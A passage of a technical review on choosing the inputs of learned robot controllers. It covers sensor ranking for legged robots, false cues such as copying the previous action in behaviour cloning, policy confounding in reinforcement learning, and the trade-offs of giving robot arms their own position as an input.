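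The reduced controllers scored slightly lower on all three skills, so these results are good evidence that a designer can remove two thirds of the inputs with little loss of performance, but not that having fewer inputs makes a controller more robust.

The two columns of results measure different things. A robot that stands still uses little torque and keeps its body level at the right height, so it could score well on three of the five measures. If the full bounding controller scores about equally on all five, an average loss of 6.3% could mean a loss of 6.3% on each measure or of nearly a third on only one. Forward speed is more informative about a gait, so it would be a better measure for judging both kinds of reduced controller.

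Any gain in robustness from having fewer sensors would probably show up on a real robot, where readings are noisy and some have to be estimated. Yu and colleagues make this argument, but their tests are in simulation. One of their key types, linear velocity, has no sensor of its own. A real A1 estimates it by combining leg movements with measured acceleration, so a controller that needs linear velocity also needs estimation software. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) describes the opposite choice for another four-legged robot, the Unitree B1. Its controller includes foot contact and leaves out linear velocity, partly to avoid needing an estimator.

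### Starting poses and a harmful input

Yu and colleagues' comparison of the full and reduced controllers does not isolate the effect of removing sensors, because the starting poses used in training also differed. They started each training episode of the full controller from a random pose. They started the reduced controllers from a few hand-designed key poses, such as stages of a trot, because most random poses are unbalanced or far from the desired movement.

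Training from a narrow range of starting poses can make learning easier but leave the controller much less general. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker from nearly identical poses. It scored 2,459 when tested from those same poses, but only 199 when tested from poses spread over half of each joint's range. A walker trained from the wider range of poses scored 1,793 in the second test.

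The key poses probably favoured the reduced controllers, so removing sensors would harm performance more than the table suggests. Separating the two effects would require training a controller on each set of inputs with each kind of start, or four controllers per skill. Yu and colleagues plot learning curves for key sensors with random starts, but the percentages in the table come from controllers trained with key poses.

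Learning may also have been harder for the full controller because it received the robot's position in the world, including how far it had travelled. Kim and Ha (2020), in *Observation Space Matters*, added horizontal position to the inputs of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and learning slowed markedly. Adding a clock reading or random numbers made no noticeable difference. They suspect that an input does the most harm when it appears useful early in training but is irrelevant in the long run.

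Their tests also show why an input's influence is a poor guide to its usefulness. They trained controllers while randomly blanking a share of the inputs, so that no controller could depend too heavily on any one, and then replaced each input in turn with random values. With 1% of inputs blanked in training, scrambling horizontal position cut the score from 2,685 to 983, so that input looked essential. With 10% blanked, scrambling it raised the score from 1,051 to 1,451, so it looked harmful. A controller can depend heavily on an input it would have been better off without, and a ranking by influence would keep that input.

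In the quadruped study, body position ranked low, so the procedure correctly removed it. But the full controller and the controller with only low-ranked sensors both received body position, which may have lowered their scores. The second controller also received foot positions, which are computed from the joint angles and so carry much of the same information. It therefore probably failed to trot or bound more because it lacked gravity and velocity than because it lacked joint angles.

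### Foot contact and the clock

The low rank of foot contact is surprising, since many traditional walking controllers are built around it. One possible explanation is that, for trotting and bounding, Yu and colleagues gave every controller a clock, two extra numbers that track the phase of the gait. They found that the robot could not learn a cyclic movement without it. They left the clock out of the ranking, but when they scored it separately, it accounted for 28% of total importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any sensor. If the sensors' relative shares stay the same, including the clock would reduce the key types' share from 80% to about 58% in trotting and 50% in bounding.

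The clock's influence peaks when feet land or leave the ground, which is when contact sensors would be most informative. Because a fixed clock sets the rhythm, the controller has less need for contact sensing. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that load feedback might matter more if the robot's sensors could adjust the clock.

*CPG-RL* (Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2022), a study of the same model of robot, supports this explanation. Bellegarda and Ijspeert gave each of the A1's legs an adjustable rhythm generator and trained a controller to set the legs' rhythms and step lengths. The smallest version of the controller received only the state of these generators and four yes-or-no foot contact signals, which was enough for the robot to walk forward at a set speed. Foot contact was its only outside information, and it did not receive joint positions, one of the most important types in Yu and colleagues'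 ranking.

The robot still needs its joint sensors because the low-level motor controllers use them to follow the commands. Removing an input from the learned controller saves hardware only if nothing else on the robot uses that sensor.

In most other comparisons, contact signals also added little on flat ground. Reda and colleagues removed them from four simulated robots, and only the one with the most contact points, six, performed worse. Kim and Ha used an automatic search that adds groups of inputs and keeps them if learning improves. Over 30 runs on three walking or running robots, it selected linear velocity 26 times and foot contact 5 times.

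On flat ground, a controller can often infer contact from the robot's body height and leg angles. This is harder on uneven ground and harder still on soft ground, where a foot sinks before it bears weight. Yu and colleagues did not test soft ground, so their ranking does not justify removing the contact sensors from a robot that will walk on sand or snow.

### Retraining without one input

In *Acrobotics*, Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025) provide a useful check because they retrained a controller once for each input, with that input set to zero. The controller moved a simulated ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, through an obstacle course with boxes, stairs and gaps. It also received a map of the ground's height. The maximum score is 1, with points subtracted for stumbles and for finishing too early or too late.

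| Input removed | Course completed | Score | Rank in Yu and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% or more | 0.73 to 0.97 | |
| Joint positions | 0% | 0.00 | key |
| Linear velocity | 10% | 0.06 | key |
| Previous action | 19% | 0.12 | not included |
| Roll and pitch | 75% | 0.75 | key, as gravity |
| Joint velocities | 77% | 0.60 | low |
| Angular velocity | 82% | 0.85 | key for bounding |
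| Foot contact | 86% | 0.64 | low |

Joint positions and linear velocity rank highest under both methods. The rankings differ in the middle of the list, where removing joint velocities does more damage than removing angular velocity. The ranges in the top row come from only four controllers, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

The previous action was vital on the obstacle course, but Yu and colleagues did not include it among the nine types they ranked. A ranking can only compare the inputs on the designer's list. In *HWC-Loco* (2025), integrated gradients ranked a different quantity highest for a humanoid robot, an encoding of its zero moment point. This point on the ground indicates how close the robot is to tipping over.

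Rankings also change with the terrain. *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) compares two controllers for a walking robot. One receives a summary of the robot's motion based on an inverted pendulum model, and the other also receives joint information. On simulated stairs, the simpler controller averaged 6.5 steps before failing and the richer one averaged 10.0. In the richer controller, joint positions had more influence as the terrain became more complex, and the summary had less. A designer who ranked the inputs on flat ground might have removed joint inputs that help on stairs.

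### Removing an inertial sensor from a humanoid

In *Blind Dexterity* (2026), Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues removed two of the quadruped study's four key input types at once, gravity and angular velocity. Both come from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a sensor in the robot's body. They trained one controller to walk a Unitree G1 humanoid with the IMU, one without it, and one with neither the IMU nor the previous action. None received linear velocity. The numbers are averages over five training runs in simulation.

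| Inputs besides joint positions and velocities | Survival | Error in walking speed |
|---|---|---|
| IMU and previous action | 96.1% | 0.34 m/s |
| Previous action | 90.4% | 0.39 m/s |
| Neither | 89.1% | 0.44 m/s |

The real robot also walked with all three controllers. Removing the IMU made the controller cheaper and less robust, but the robot still kept its balance and recovered from pushes.

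The humanoid can manage without the IMU because other inputs contain some of the same information. Its joints give slightly under load, so the difference between a joint's commanded and measured positions indicates the force on it. The forces on the legs indicate which way the body is leaning. To compute this difference in positions, the controller needs its previous action, which contains the commanded positions. This may also help explain why removing the previous action hurt performance so much on the obstacle course.

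When Bhatt and colleagues gave the simulated robot a single hard push, the controller that received the previous action as an input recovered and the one without it did not. Neither controller had an IMU, and their survival rates differed by only 1.3 percentage points, so a designer who compared only those rates might well have removed the previous action.

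## Finding inputs that teach the controller a false cue

Two of the walking robots in the previous section did much worse without their previous action as an input. Both learned through reinforcement learning, in which a controller that merely repeated its previous action would have fallen over and lost reward. Behaviour cloning has no such penalty during training. People mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so the previous action predicts the expert's next one very well. A cloned controller that relies on it can fail badly, even when the input is perfectly accurate.

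### An accurate input that stops a car from braking

Suppose an expert drives towards a traffic light for 100 steps. The expert's action is "go" for the first 50 steps and "brake" for the other 50, after the light turns red. The action changes only once, so a controller that copies the previous action is right on 98 of the 99 steps that have a previous action.

In closed loop, the previous action now comes from the controller instead of the expert. The controller starts with "go", copies it at every step, and never brakes.

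A second controller uses only the camera, not the previous action. It misreads the light on 5% of steps, so it is right on about 95% of the recording, and a designer who compared prediction errors would discard it. On the road, it brakes as soon as it reads the light correctly. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses a red light three steps in a row is about 1 in 8,000.

Training rewards accurate predictions, so the controller quickly learns to copy the previous action, which is wrong in only one of 99 transitions. With so little error left, training does little to connect the red light with braking. When the controller drives, each action becomes the next input, so it repeats a single wrong action. This failure is called the copycat problem, a form of causal confusion.

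A designer can introduce this false cue without deliberately adding the previous action as an input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that can see a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. A controller trained to imitate the driver from these images can learn to brake only when the indicator is already on. Masking the dashboard removes the false cue.

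### The 2019 experiments

De Haan and colleagues tested controllers on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley; the one-legged robot Hopper; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained the controllers in pairs, using the same demonstrations and network design for both. One controller in each pair also received the previous action, as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. In MountainCar and Hopper, the other received random noise in place of the previous action, so both had the same number of inputs and differed only in what that one input contained.

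All the controllers predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. Controllers without the previous action as an input approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the controller with the previous action made better predictions but earned less reward.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained two controllers to drive in a realistic video game. One received the car's past path and the other did not.

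| | With past path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 ± 1.8 | 1.3 ± 0.8 |
| Collisions | 6.5 ± 5.7 | 3.4 ± 2.6 |

The controller given the past path predicted better but drove about half as far. It also had nearly twice as many collisions on average, though the counts varied widely.

The evidence is less consistent for generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which runs the controller during training and rewards it when its behaviour is hard to tell apart from the expert's. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (Qi, Abbeel and Grover, 2022) reports that GAIL's average score on Hopper fell from 3,506 to 579 when the previous action was added to the controller's inputs. De Haan and colleagues found no significant difference when they made the same addition. One likely reason for the different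 results is that Qi and colleagues ran a transfer test, in which conditions changed between training and use.

### Testing which inputs are true causes

Recorded data may not reveal which inputs are false cues. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input shares with the expert's action. The two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the false cue shared 0.65. Ranking the inputs this way would put the false cue above one of the true causes.

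A standard statistical test for causes did no better. It checks whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs carried less than 0.03 bits, so the test would have rejected the true causes as well. The car's position and speed follow directly from the previous step, so they add little information.

De Haan and colleagues therefore ran experiments on the controller itself. They first trained one network to act on any subset of the inputs. For each training example, they drew a random mask, a list of zeros and ones, and blanked every input marked zero. The network received both the masked inputs and the mask. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ masks, which is more than a billion for the 30 image features they used in Pong.

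They then ran the controller with different masks and recorded the total reward of each run. A linear regression weighted each input by how much its presence raised the reward, and inputs with higher weights appeared more often in later masks. An input that makes the controller copy itself gets a low weight because runs that include it earn less reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, this procedure kept the true causes, dropped the false cue and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of runs.

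The method needs a reward for each run. If an expert is available instead, the designer can find the states where the masked controllers disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and keep the mask whose controller best matches the expert's answers. This worked on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games.

Both versions assume that each input is either a cause or a false cue. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each number mixed all three quantities, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Camera pixels also mix quantities, so images need a step to separate them first, and in the Atari games that step reduced the reward somewhat. Giving each input its own weight can also misstate the importance of inputs that matter only in combination.

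### Causal confusion or covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal diagnosis. They argue that the 2019 experiments contain no true confounder, because the learner could observe every variable involved. They attribute the failures to covariate shift, a difference between the inputs in training and in use, which grows when a controller's actions affect what it observes next.

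Suppose a controller errs on a fraction ε of the expert's steps, and a run lasts T steps. After one mistake, it may face unfamiliar situations and keep making errors for the rest of the run, so the expected number of errors can reach T²ε. If an expert labels the situations the controller reaches, and a mistake does no lasting damage, the expected number is at most Tε. For a 100-step drive with a 1% error rate, these limits are 100 errors and one error. The copying controller makes 50 errors, one for every step after the light turns red.

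On this account, cloning recovers the expert's rule if the demonstrations are unlimited and cover every situation, and the controller can represent the rule. The driving example fits this account because a controller that always reads the light correctly scores 99 out of 99 and beats the copier.

Covering every situation is hard, however. Suppose the controller also receives the previous camera image. The rule "brake when the light has just turned red, and otherwise repeat the previous action" also scores 99 out of 99, but if the controller misses the change once, the car never brakes. Only a recording of someone driving on after the light turned red, and then braking, would count against this rule, and a million careful drives contain no such recording.

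To support their view, Spencer and colleagues cloned experts on seven standard tasks from 25 demonstrations each, and plain cloning came close to the expert on most of them. On Hopper it scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554. They report that weak results published in 2019 became reasonable when they repeated the experiments with stronger optimisation and other types of model. But they consider these tasks too easy to reproduce the failures engineers meet in real driving.

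They concede that a hidden common cause would make cloning fail even with infinite data. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) examines this case, in which the expert knows something that the controller has to infer from its history. Methods that learned from the controller's own runs appeared to work, but learning only from the expert's recordings could produce a controller that relies too heavily on its own past actions.

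Much of the dispute is about terminology, since both sides agree that low error on recorded data doesn't guarantee good driving. In practice, the causal diagnosis suggests first trying to find and remove the false cue, whereas covariate shift suggests first keeping the input and training on a wider range of situations. Spencer and colleagues point out that smooth control often depends on past actions, which is a good reason not to remove them from the input automatically.

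### When copying is an exact solution

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the fault that more data does not remove. The method leaves a large robot controller, the base model, unchanged and trains a small added module to correct it. A human operator takes over when the base model goes wrong, and the module's training target is the operator's action minus the base model's action.

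Suppose the base model commands a movement of 10 mm and the operator moves 12 mm, so the module's target is +2 mm. Later, in the same scene, the base model commands 7 mm and the operator again moves 12 mm, so the target is +5 mm. If the module receives the base action b as an input, the rule 12 − b fits both targets exactly. The module has then learned the operator's whole action instead of just the correction, and the robot moves b + (12 − b) = 12 mm whatever the base model commands.

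The general proof takes one line. If h is the operator's action and Δ is the module's correction, then

Δ − (h − b) = (b + Δ) − h

The left side is the module's error, and the right side is the error of a controller that clones the operator directly. They are equal for every training example, so the best possible correction is the best possible clone minus b. Guo and colleagues' theorem rests on four assumptions:

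- The base model is fixed, and the module receives its action along with the camera images and the robot's state.
- The target is the operator's action minus the base action.
- The module can represent any function of its inputs.
- The training loss depends only on the gap between the module's output and the target.

The result holds for any training set, so collecting more takeovers does not remove the equivalence. Guo and colleagues distinguish this from the copycat problem, where the previous action only happens to predict the right answer, because here the base action is part of the answer.

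A direct clone of the operator could work well with enough takeovers, so the theorem does not imply that the result will be bad. But a small module has to learn the whole task from only a few takeovers, in the situations where a much larger model failed. Guo and colleagues' training also penalises large corrections, which breaks the exact equality and pulls the robot back towards the base action.

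In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the base model succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Adding a module that did not receive the base action as input raised this to 95%, while adding one that did lowered it to 40%. The second module still improved the pad's overlap with the target, from 39.3% to 50.9%. In many of its failures, the gripper hovered above the target and made small adjustments until time ran out.

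As a remedy, Guo and colleagues give the module only the length of the base model's intended movement. A large enough module could probably reconstruct the rest, since the base model computes its action from the same images. But withholding the rest makes the cancellation harder to learn, which seems to be enough for a small module.

### Habits that a controller creates for itself

A controller trained by reinforcement learning doesn't copy an expert, but its own behavior can still create false cues. As it settles on one way of doing a task, it encounters fewer situations, and inputs that were unrelated at first become correlated. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

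One test environment is the Frozen T-Maze. The controller receives a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The controller always observes its location but has to remember the signal.

After some training, the controller always takes the upper path when the signal is green and the lower path when it is purple. From then on, its location reveals the colour, so it can ignore the signal without losing any reward. Suau and colleagues then tested it in the same maze with an added patch of ice that pushes it from one path to the other.

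They compared two training methods, each over ten runs. PPO learns only from the current controller's experience, and its score in the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the controller committed to its two paths. DQN also learns from the stored experience of earlier versions of the controller. With 100,000 stored steps, it performed optimally in both mazes, but with only 10,000, its score in the icy maze also fell.

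To confirm the cause, Suau and colleagues swapped the colour of the remembered signal and measured how much the controller's choices changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap strongly affected its choices near the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, it had no effect there.

This result weakens the case for letting a learner discard information it does not currently need. On the controller's usual paths, location alone is a sufficient representation, but the minimal representation for the whole maze also includes the signal. A controller that uses only location works until something pushes it off those paths. Suau and colleagues tested only simple grid worlds and did not establish how common the fault is in realistic tasks.

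In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) found that one common training technique reduces this effect. The technique scores each action by its advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the average across all situations the controller treats as the same. This multiplies the influence of each combination of situation and action by 1 − p, where p is the combination's share of those cases. The influence of a habitual combination with a 95% share is multiplied by 0.05, and that of a rare one with a 5% share by 0.95, so habits dominate the training less.

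The test was a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. In training, controllers always had the key by the time they neared the door. When Suau started them next to the door without the key, those trained on raw totals failed, while those trained on advantages coped. Using advantages can only be a partial remedy, since PPO normally uses them already and still failed on the ice.

### Comparing the remedies

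Removing the input is the simplest remedy, and it worked for the pad-placing robot. It works less well when other inputs carry the same cue. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a controller to imitate an expert flying a simulated drone through forests, and the controller copied its own previous command. When Lee removed that input, the controller copied the drone's measured velocity instead, which is nearly the same quantity. Removing velocity too would leave the controller without information it probably needs.

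Adding noise keeps the input but makes it less reliable. If the designer replaces the previous action with a random choice of "go" or "brake" on 20% of the training steps, a controller that copies this input is right only 89% of the time, so one that reads the light correctly on 95% of steps now has a lower error. But the noise also degrades any useful information in the input.

Randomly blanking the input is a common variant. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, it helped on MountainCar and Hopper, though much less than their own method. Among the Atari games, it helped only on UpNDown. A likely weakness is that the network can tell when the input is present and copy it then. Noise in the actions can also prevent policy confounding. When Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of PPO's actions with random ones during training, its score in the icy maze no longer fell. Random noise was not enough in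 their version of the key-and-door task.

Expert corrections address the feedback directly. In the standard method, DAgger, the controller acts, the expert labels the situations it reaches, and the designer retrains the controller on the old and new data. In the driving example, the copying controller drives past the red light, and the expert labels 50 steps "brake" where the previous action was "go". Over the original recording and the corrected drive, copying the previous action is now right on only 147 of 198 transitions (74%).

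Having an expert correct the controller takes a lot of the expert's time. De Haan and colleagues found that DAgger needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. On Lee's drone, the first round of corrections raised success from zero to 21.1%, but success fell to 12.8% after the second. Third rounds that also removed inputs, blanked them or gave more weight to moments of change reached at most 15.6%. Lee trained each version only once, so the differences between rounds are uncertain. The expert also had information that the drone lacked, which may partly explain why success stopped improving.

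A simulator can sometimes replace the expert. Spencer and colleagues show that if the recordings cover every situation at least occasionally, the designer can run the controller in simulation, find the situations it reaches more often than the expert did, and give those more weight in training. Qi and colleagues used a simulator at run time to try several candidate actions before choosing one. On Hopper, with the previous action added to the controller's inputs, this raised the average score from 579 to 1,717, less than half the expert's 3,570.

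Some false cues come from how people collected the demonstrations. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. White backgrounds coincided with horizontal pulls in the demonstrations, and the robot succeeded in 44% of trials. Finding the demonstrations that caused the failures and rebalancing the data raised its success rate to 84%. Rebalancing is less promising for the copycat problem, because almost every smooth demonstration contains the false cue.

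People can also mark what matters while they teach a robot. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cup that always stands beside a bowl. "Go to the cup" and "go to the place beside the bowl" fit the demonstrations equally well, and the robot can't learn which is meant from more demonstrations with the same arrangement. In the paper's method, the teacher sticks small markers on the relevant objects and names them aloud. Software then blacks out the rest of each image, and the robot learns the task from what remains. A second network learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the robot needs no markers or speech afterwards.

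Dai and colleagues tested this with ten people, who taught a robot to place a cup under a coffee machine. Each had five minutes per method, enough for about 11 plain demonstrations or nine with markers and speech. With seven minutes of pooled data per method, the robot succeeded in more than 77% of tests with the marked demonstrations and about 40% with the plain ones. Eight participants had interacted with robots before, so novices might do less well. The marker-and-speech method also depends on the teacher knowing which objects matter, and it does not stop a controller from copying its own past movements.

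With the same amount of human time, one remedy can work much better than another. Guo and colleagues spent two hours correcting a real robot that plugs connectors into sockets. Retraining the whole base model on the corrections, in a version of DAgger, raised the robot's success rate from 10% to 20%. Training their small module on the corrections, without the base action as an input, raised the rate to 53.3%. Each figure comes from 30 trials.

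If the false cue is a separate input that the task does not need, removing it is probably the best first step. If the input is useful, or other inputs carry the same cue, the designer needs data from the controller's own runs. Marking helps most with clutter in camera images.

### Comparing offline error with closed-loop success

The copycat problem is easy to miss because error on held-out demonstrations, the usual measure of progress, is low. Lee's drone had a median error of 0.02 m/s on the expert's flights but completed none of 60 missions. The following routine, based largely on Lee's tests, can find the fault in a cloned controller.

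1. Measure the offline error, and compare it with the error of a rule that simply repeats the previous action. Score the moments when the expert's action changes separately. In the driving example, copying scores 99% overall and zero at the one change.
2. Run the controller in closed loop and count successes. If both results are poor, the controller has not learned the task, or it lacks an input. If the offline error is low and the controller still fails, suspect a false cue or errors that build up over the run.
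3. Replace one input at a time with its value from another moment, and measure how much the action changes. When Lee swapped the drone's last command, its new command changed by 0.85 m/s. Swapping the camera image or the goal changed it by only 0.01 m/s, so the drone was flying almost without regard to either.
4. Retrain without the suspect input, and run both controllers from the same starting conditions. If the offline error rises and closed-loop success improves, the input was a false cue. If success does not improve, repeat the swaps, since the controller may now copy something else.
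5. After any remedy, repeat the swaps both on the expert's data and on situations that the controller itself reaches. Lee's drone still copied its last command on the expert's flights after the corrections.

An input with a large effect in the third step may be useful rather than harmful. The humanoid without an inertial sensor, for example, needed its previous action to recover from a hard push. Distinguishing a useful input from a false cue requires the closed-loop comparison.

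Testing also requires enough runs to be informative. A controller that fails all 60 of its missions could still have a true success rate of up to about 5%, and confirming a small difference between two controllers may take hundreds of runs.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning may have no expert recordings to compare with. The designer can instead compare its success rate on its usual path with its success rate after a disturbance, such as an unusual starting point or a few forced actions. The task should still be solvable after the disturbance, so that a failure points to the controller's learned behavior rather than to an impossible test.

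## Whether a robot arm should be given its own position

A robot arm's joint sensors measure where its hand is, and most learned arm controllers receive that measurement along with camera images. The measurement is accurate, and the arm needs the sensors anyway to carry out its movements. But a controller trained by behaviour cloning can rely on it wrongly, learning where the expert's hand went instead of which object it went to. Studies from 2025 and 2026 conflict on whether to remove it. Removing the position input raised success from 0% to 98% in one set of tests and lowered it from 99.6% to 18.2% in another.

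### A table at a new height

In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) taught a robot to pick up a pen and put it in a holder. They started from π0, a large pretrained controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and trained it further on 300 demonstrations, all with the table 80 cm high and the holder in the same place. They then ran 30 trials at each of three table heights. The robot always had an overhead camera, plus either one ordinary camera or two wide-angle cameras on its wrist.

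| Position input | Wrist cameras | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | one ordinary | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Yes, corrected for the table height | one ordinary | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Yes, with up to 5 cm of random noise in training | one ordinary | 30/30 | 24/30 | 11/30 |
| No | one ordinary | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |
| No | two wide-angle | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |

Every version performed perfectly at the training height, so testing only there would have revealed no problem. A controller can fit the demonstrations by lowering the hand to a fixed height rather than to the pen. On a table 8 cm lower, such a controller would close its gripper above the pen.

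Zhao and colleagues corrected the height reading for the difference in table height, so that a given height above the table produced the same reading as in training. This restored full success with a single ordinary camera, and at 90 cm it worked better than removing the input. The result suggests that the problem is where the position is measured from, although they conclude that position inputs inherently limit how well a controller copes with new layouts. Removing the input still has the practical advantage that nobody has to measure the table.

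Noise helped only partly, perhaps because it covered errors of up to 5 cm and the new tables were off by 8 and 10 cm. More varied demonstrations helped less. With two wide-angle cameras, a controller with the position input and demonstrations at every centimetre from 75 to 84 cm succeeded in only 11.7% of trials at the two new heights. Both heights were outside that range, so we can't judge from this how well demonstrations from 72 to 90 cm would have worked.

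Removing the position input also helped controllers other than π0 and tasks other than the pen task. ACT and Diffusion Policy never succeeded at the new heights with the input, but reached success rates of 93.3% and 86.7% without it. When Zhao and colleagues moved the arms of a shirt-folding robot 15 cm sideways, removing the input raised success from 18.3% to 83.4%. The skill also transferred more easily to a different robot without the input. After 5,000 further training steps on the second robot, the shirt-folding controller succeeded in 70% of trials without the input and 33.3% with it.

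### Relative movements and adequate cameras

These gains depend on how the controller expresses its actions. Suppose the hand is 10 cm above a pen, on a table either 72 or 90 cm high. The wrist cameras give the same picture in both cases. If the action is a relative hand movement, the correct action in both cases is to move down 10 cm. If the action is an absolute target, the correct target height is 72 cm for one table and 90 cm for the other, and the wrist images alone are not enough to determine which.

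Relative joint movements have a similar problem. If an arm has a single rigid link one metre long, raising the joint by 5 degrees from horizontal lifts the hand 8.7 cm. Raising it by the same amount from 45 degrees lifts the hand only 5.9 cm and pulls it back 6.4 cm. A controller without access to the joint angle therefore cannot predict how far a given joint movement will lift the hand or pull it back.

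Zhao and colleagues tested all four action formats without the position input. Each scored 100% in the training layout. At new table heights, relative hand movements scored 98.4% and the other three formats scored zero. Whether the wrist images are a sufficient representation can therefore depend on the action format, even when the task is the same.

*LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark that disturbs the hardware of simulated robots, also shows this dependence. Corrupting the measured hand position by 5 cm and 8 degrees lowered the success rate of X-VLA, a controller that commands absolute hand positions, by about 20 percentage points. The same corruption changed the first action of another controller, π0.5, by no more than its normal random variation.

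The second condition is that the cameras show everything the task requires. With only the overhead camera, the pen controller without position input succeeded in 21.7% of trials at new heights and 13.3% of trials with the holder moved sideways. Adding one ordinary wrist camera raised these success rates to 86.7% and 26.7%, and using two wide-angle cameras raised them to 98.3% and 58.3%.

Removing the overhead camera then raised both to 100%. Zhao and colleagues tested this further with harder changes:

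| Change from the training layout | With overhead camera | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Table raised to 100 cm | 0% | 100% |
| Holder raised to twice its height | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| Holder moved 20 cm | 0% | 80% |

The wrist cameras move with the hand, so their pictures of the pen and holder stay similar when the table moves. The overhead picture changes, and it also shows where the arm is. The controller may therefore still use the arm's position after the designer removes it as an input, much as Lee's drone copied its measured velocity once it no longer had its previous command.

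The best pen controller therefore had fewer kinds of input than the original, but it used two wide-angle cameras instead of one ordinary one. It was simpler in that it took in fewer measured variables, but it probably did not take in fewer bits. Without an overhead view, it also had less to fall back on if a wrist camera failed.

Zhao and colleagues report two other limits. A controller that depends entirely on images may need further training if the background in those images changes, for instance when someone moves the robot and table to another part of the room. On a two-armed robot, an unfamiliar view from the idle arm's camera occasionally made that arm move unexpectedly.

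### Measuring position from the start of the task

The corrected table height worked because it gave the controller a position relative to the workspace. A robot can sometimes get a similar result without measuring anything in the room. In *When Absolute State Fails*, Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that works at the back of convenience-store shelves, standing fallen bottles upright. Two straight rails move its shoulder sideways and up or down, so the same job can start at many rail positions.

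They trained three ACT controllers on 2,500 demonstrations, about 70 hours of data. The first received the absolute rail positions and produced absolute targets. The second received each rail position minus its value at the start of the episode, and produced targets measured from the same starting point:

s′ₜ = sₜ − s₀ and a′ₜ = aₜ − s₀

Here sₜ is the rail position at time t, aₜ is the target, and s₀ is the starting position. If the robot has to lift the bottle 15 cm, starting at 60 cm on one shelf and 120 cm on another, the absolute readings run from 60 to 75 and from 120 to 135. The start-relative readings run from 0 to 15 on both. The third controller received no rail positions. Each time it planned a short sequence of actions, it produced movements relative to the rails' position at that moment.

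| Rail position input | Success, familiar places | Success, new places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Relative to the start | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |

The tests in new places used shelf positions that were missing from the training data, as well as unfamiliar bottles. The absolute controller moved so dangerously there that Alvarez and colleagues stopped the test and scored it as zero.

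Among the position inputs, the comparison varied only the two rail coordinates. All three controllers kept the absolute readings of the seven arm joints and the gripper, as well as a force sensor, so the third controller still received a good deal of information about its own body. The action format also changed along with the input. Since Zhao and colleagues found that absolute targets fail in new layouts even without a position input, the first controller's poor result may come largely from its targets. Separating the two effects would require testing other combinations, such as start-relative positions with the third controller's actions.

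There were also few trials, so the difference between 20% and 25% in new places is probably about one trial. The start-relative controller also did better there on a more detailed score (2.94 to 2.56), which gives up to four points for grasping the bottle, tipping it upright, setting it on the shelf and releasing it safely. But that controller scored lower in new places than in familiar ones, while the controller without rail positions scored slightly higher in new places.

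The start-relative reading measures how far the arm has moved since the episode began, which should help in precise stages such as lowering a bottle onto a shelf. Alvarez and colleagues report that the controller without rail positions tended to drift in such stages. In the five demonstrations they plot, the sideways rail barely moved, so its start-relative reading stayed near zero. If those demonstrations are typical, the new encoding effectively removes the sideways position and keeps a useful form of the height.

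This encoding depends on a consistent starting point. If the robot starts 5 cm higher above the shelf than in training, every later reading is off by 5 cm relative to the shelf. Alvarez and colleagues also leave rotating joints for future work. Subtracting the starting angle does not solve the single-link arm's problem, because a 5-degree movement sends the hand in a different direction depending on the starting angle.

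### How position crowds out vision

A controller with both position and images could in principle learn to rely on whichever is appropriate at each moment. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* They let an image-only controller carry out a simulated assembly task, and for ten time steps replaced its actions with those of a controller that also received position. The replacement made little difference in the middle of a steady movement, but it noticeably reduced success when the arm was changing from one movement to another, for example when it had to locate the base on which to place a part.

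The controller most needs the image to locate the object when the arm changes its movement. Lu and colleagues argue that the controller never learned to extract enough from the image at these moments, because the position input had already reduced the training error. When a gripper closes, for example, the image changes by a few pixels, while the reading for the gripper's opening changes from one to zero.

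A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a controller predicts the right distance d by adding a position term and a visual term. In training, the position signal equals d and the weaker visual signal equals 0.1d, so the prediction is

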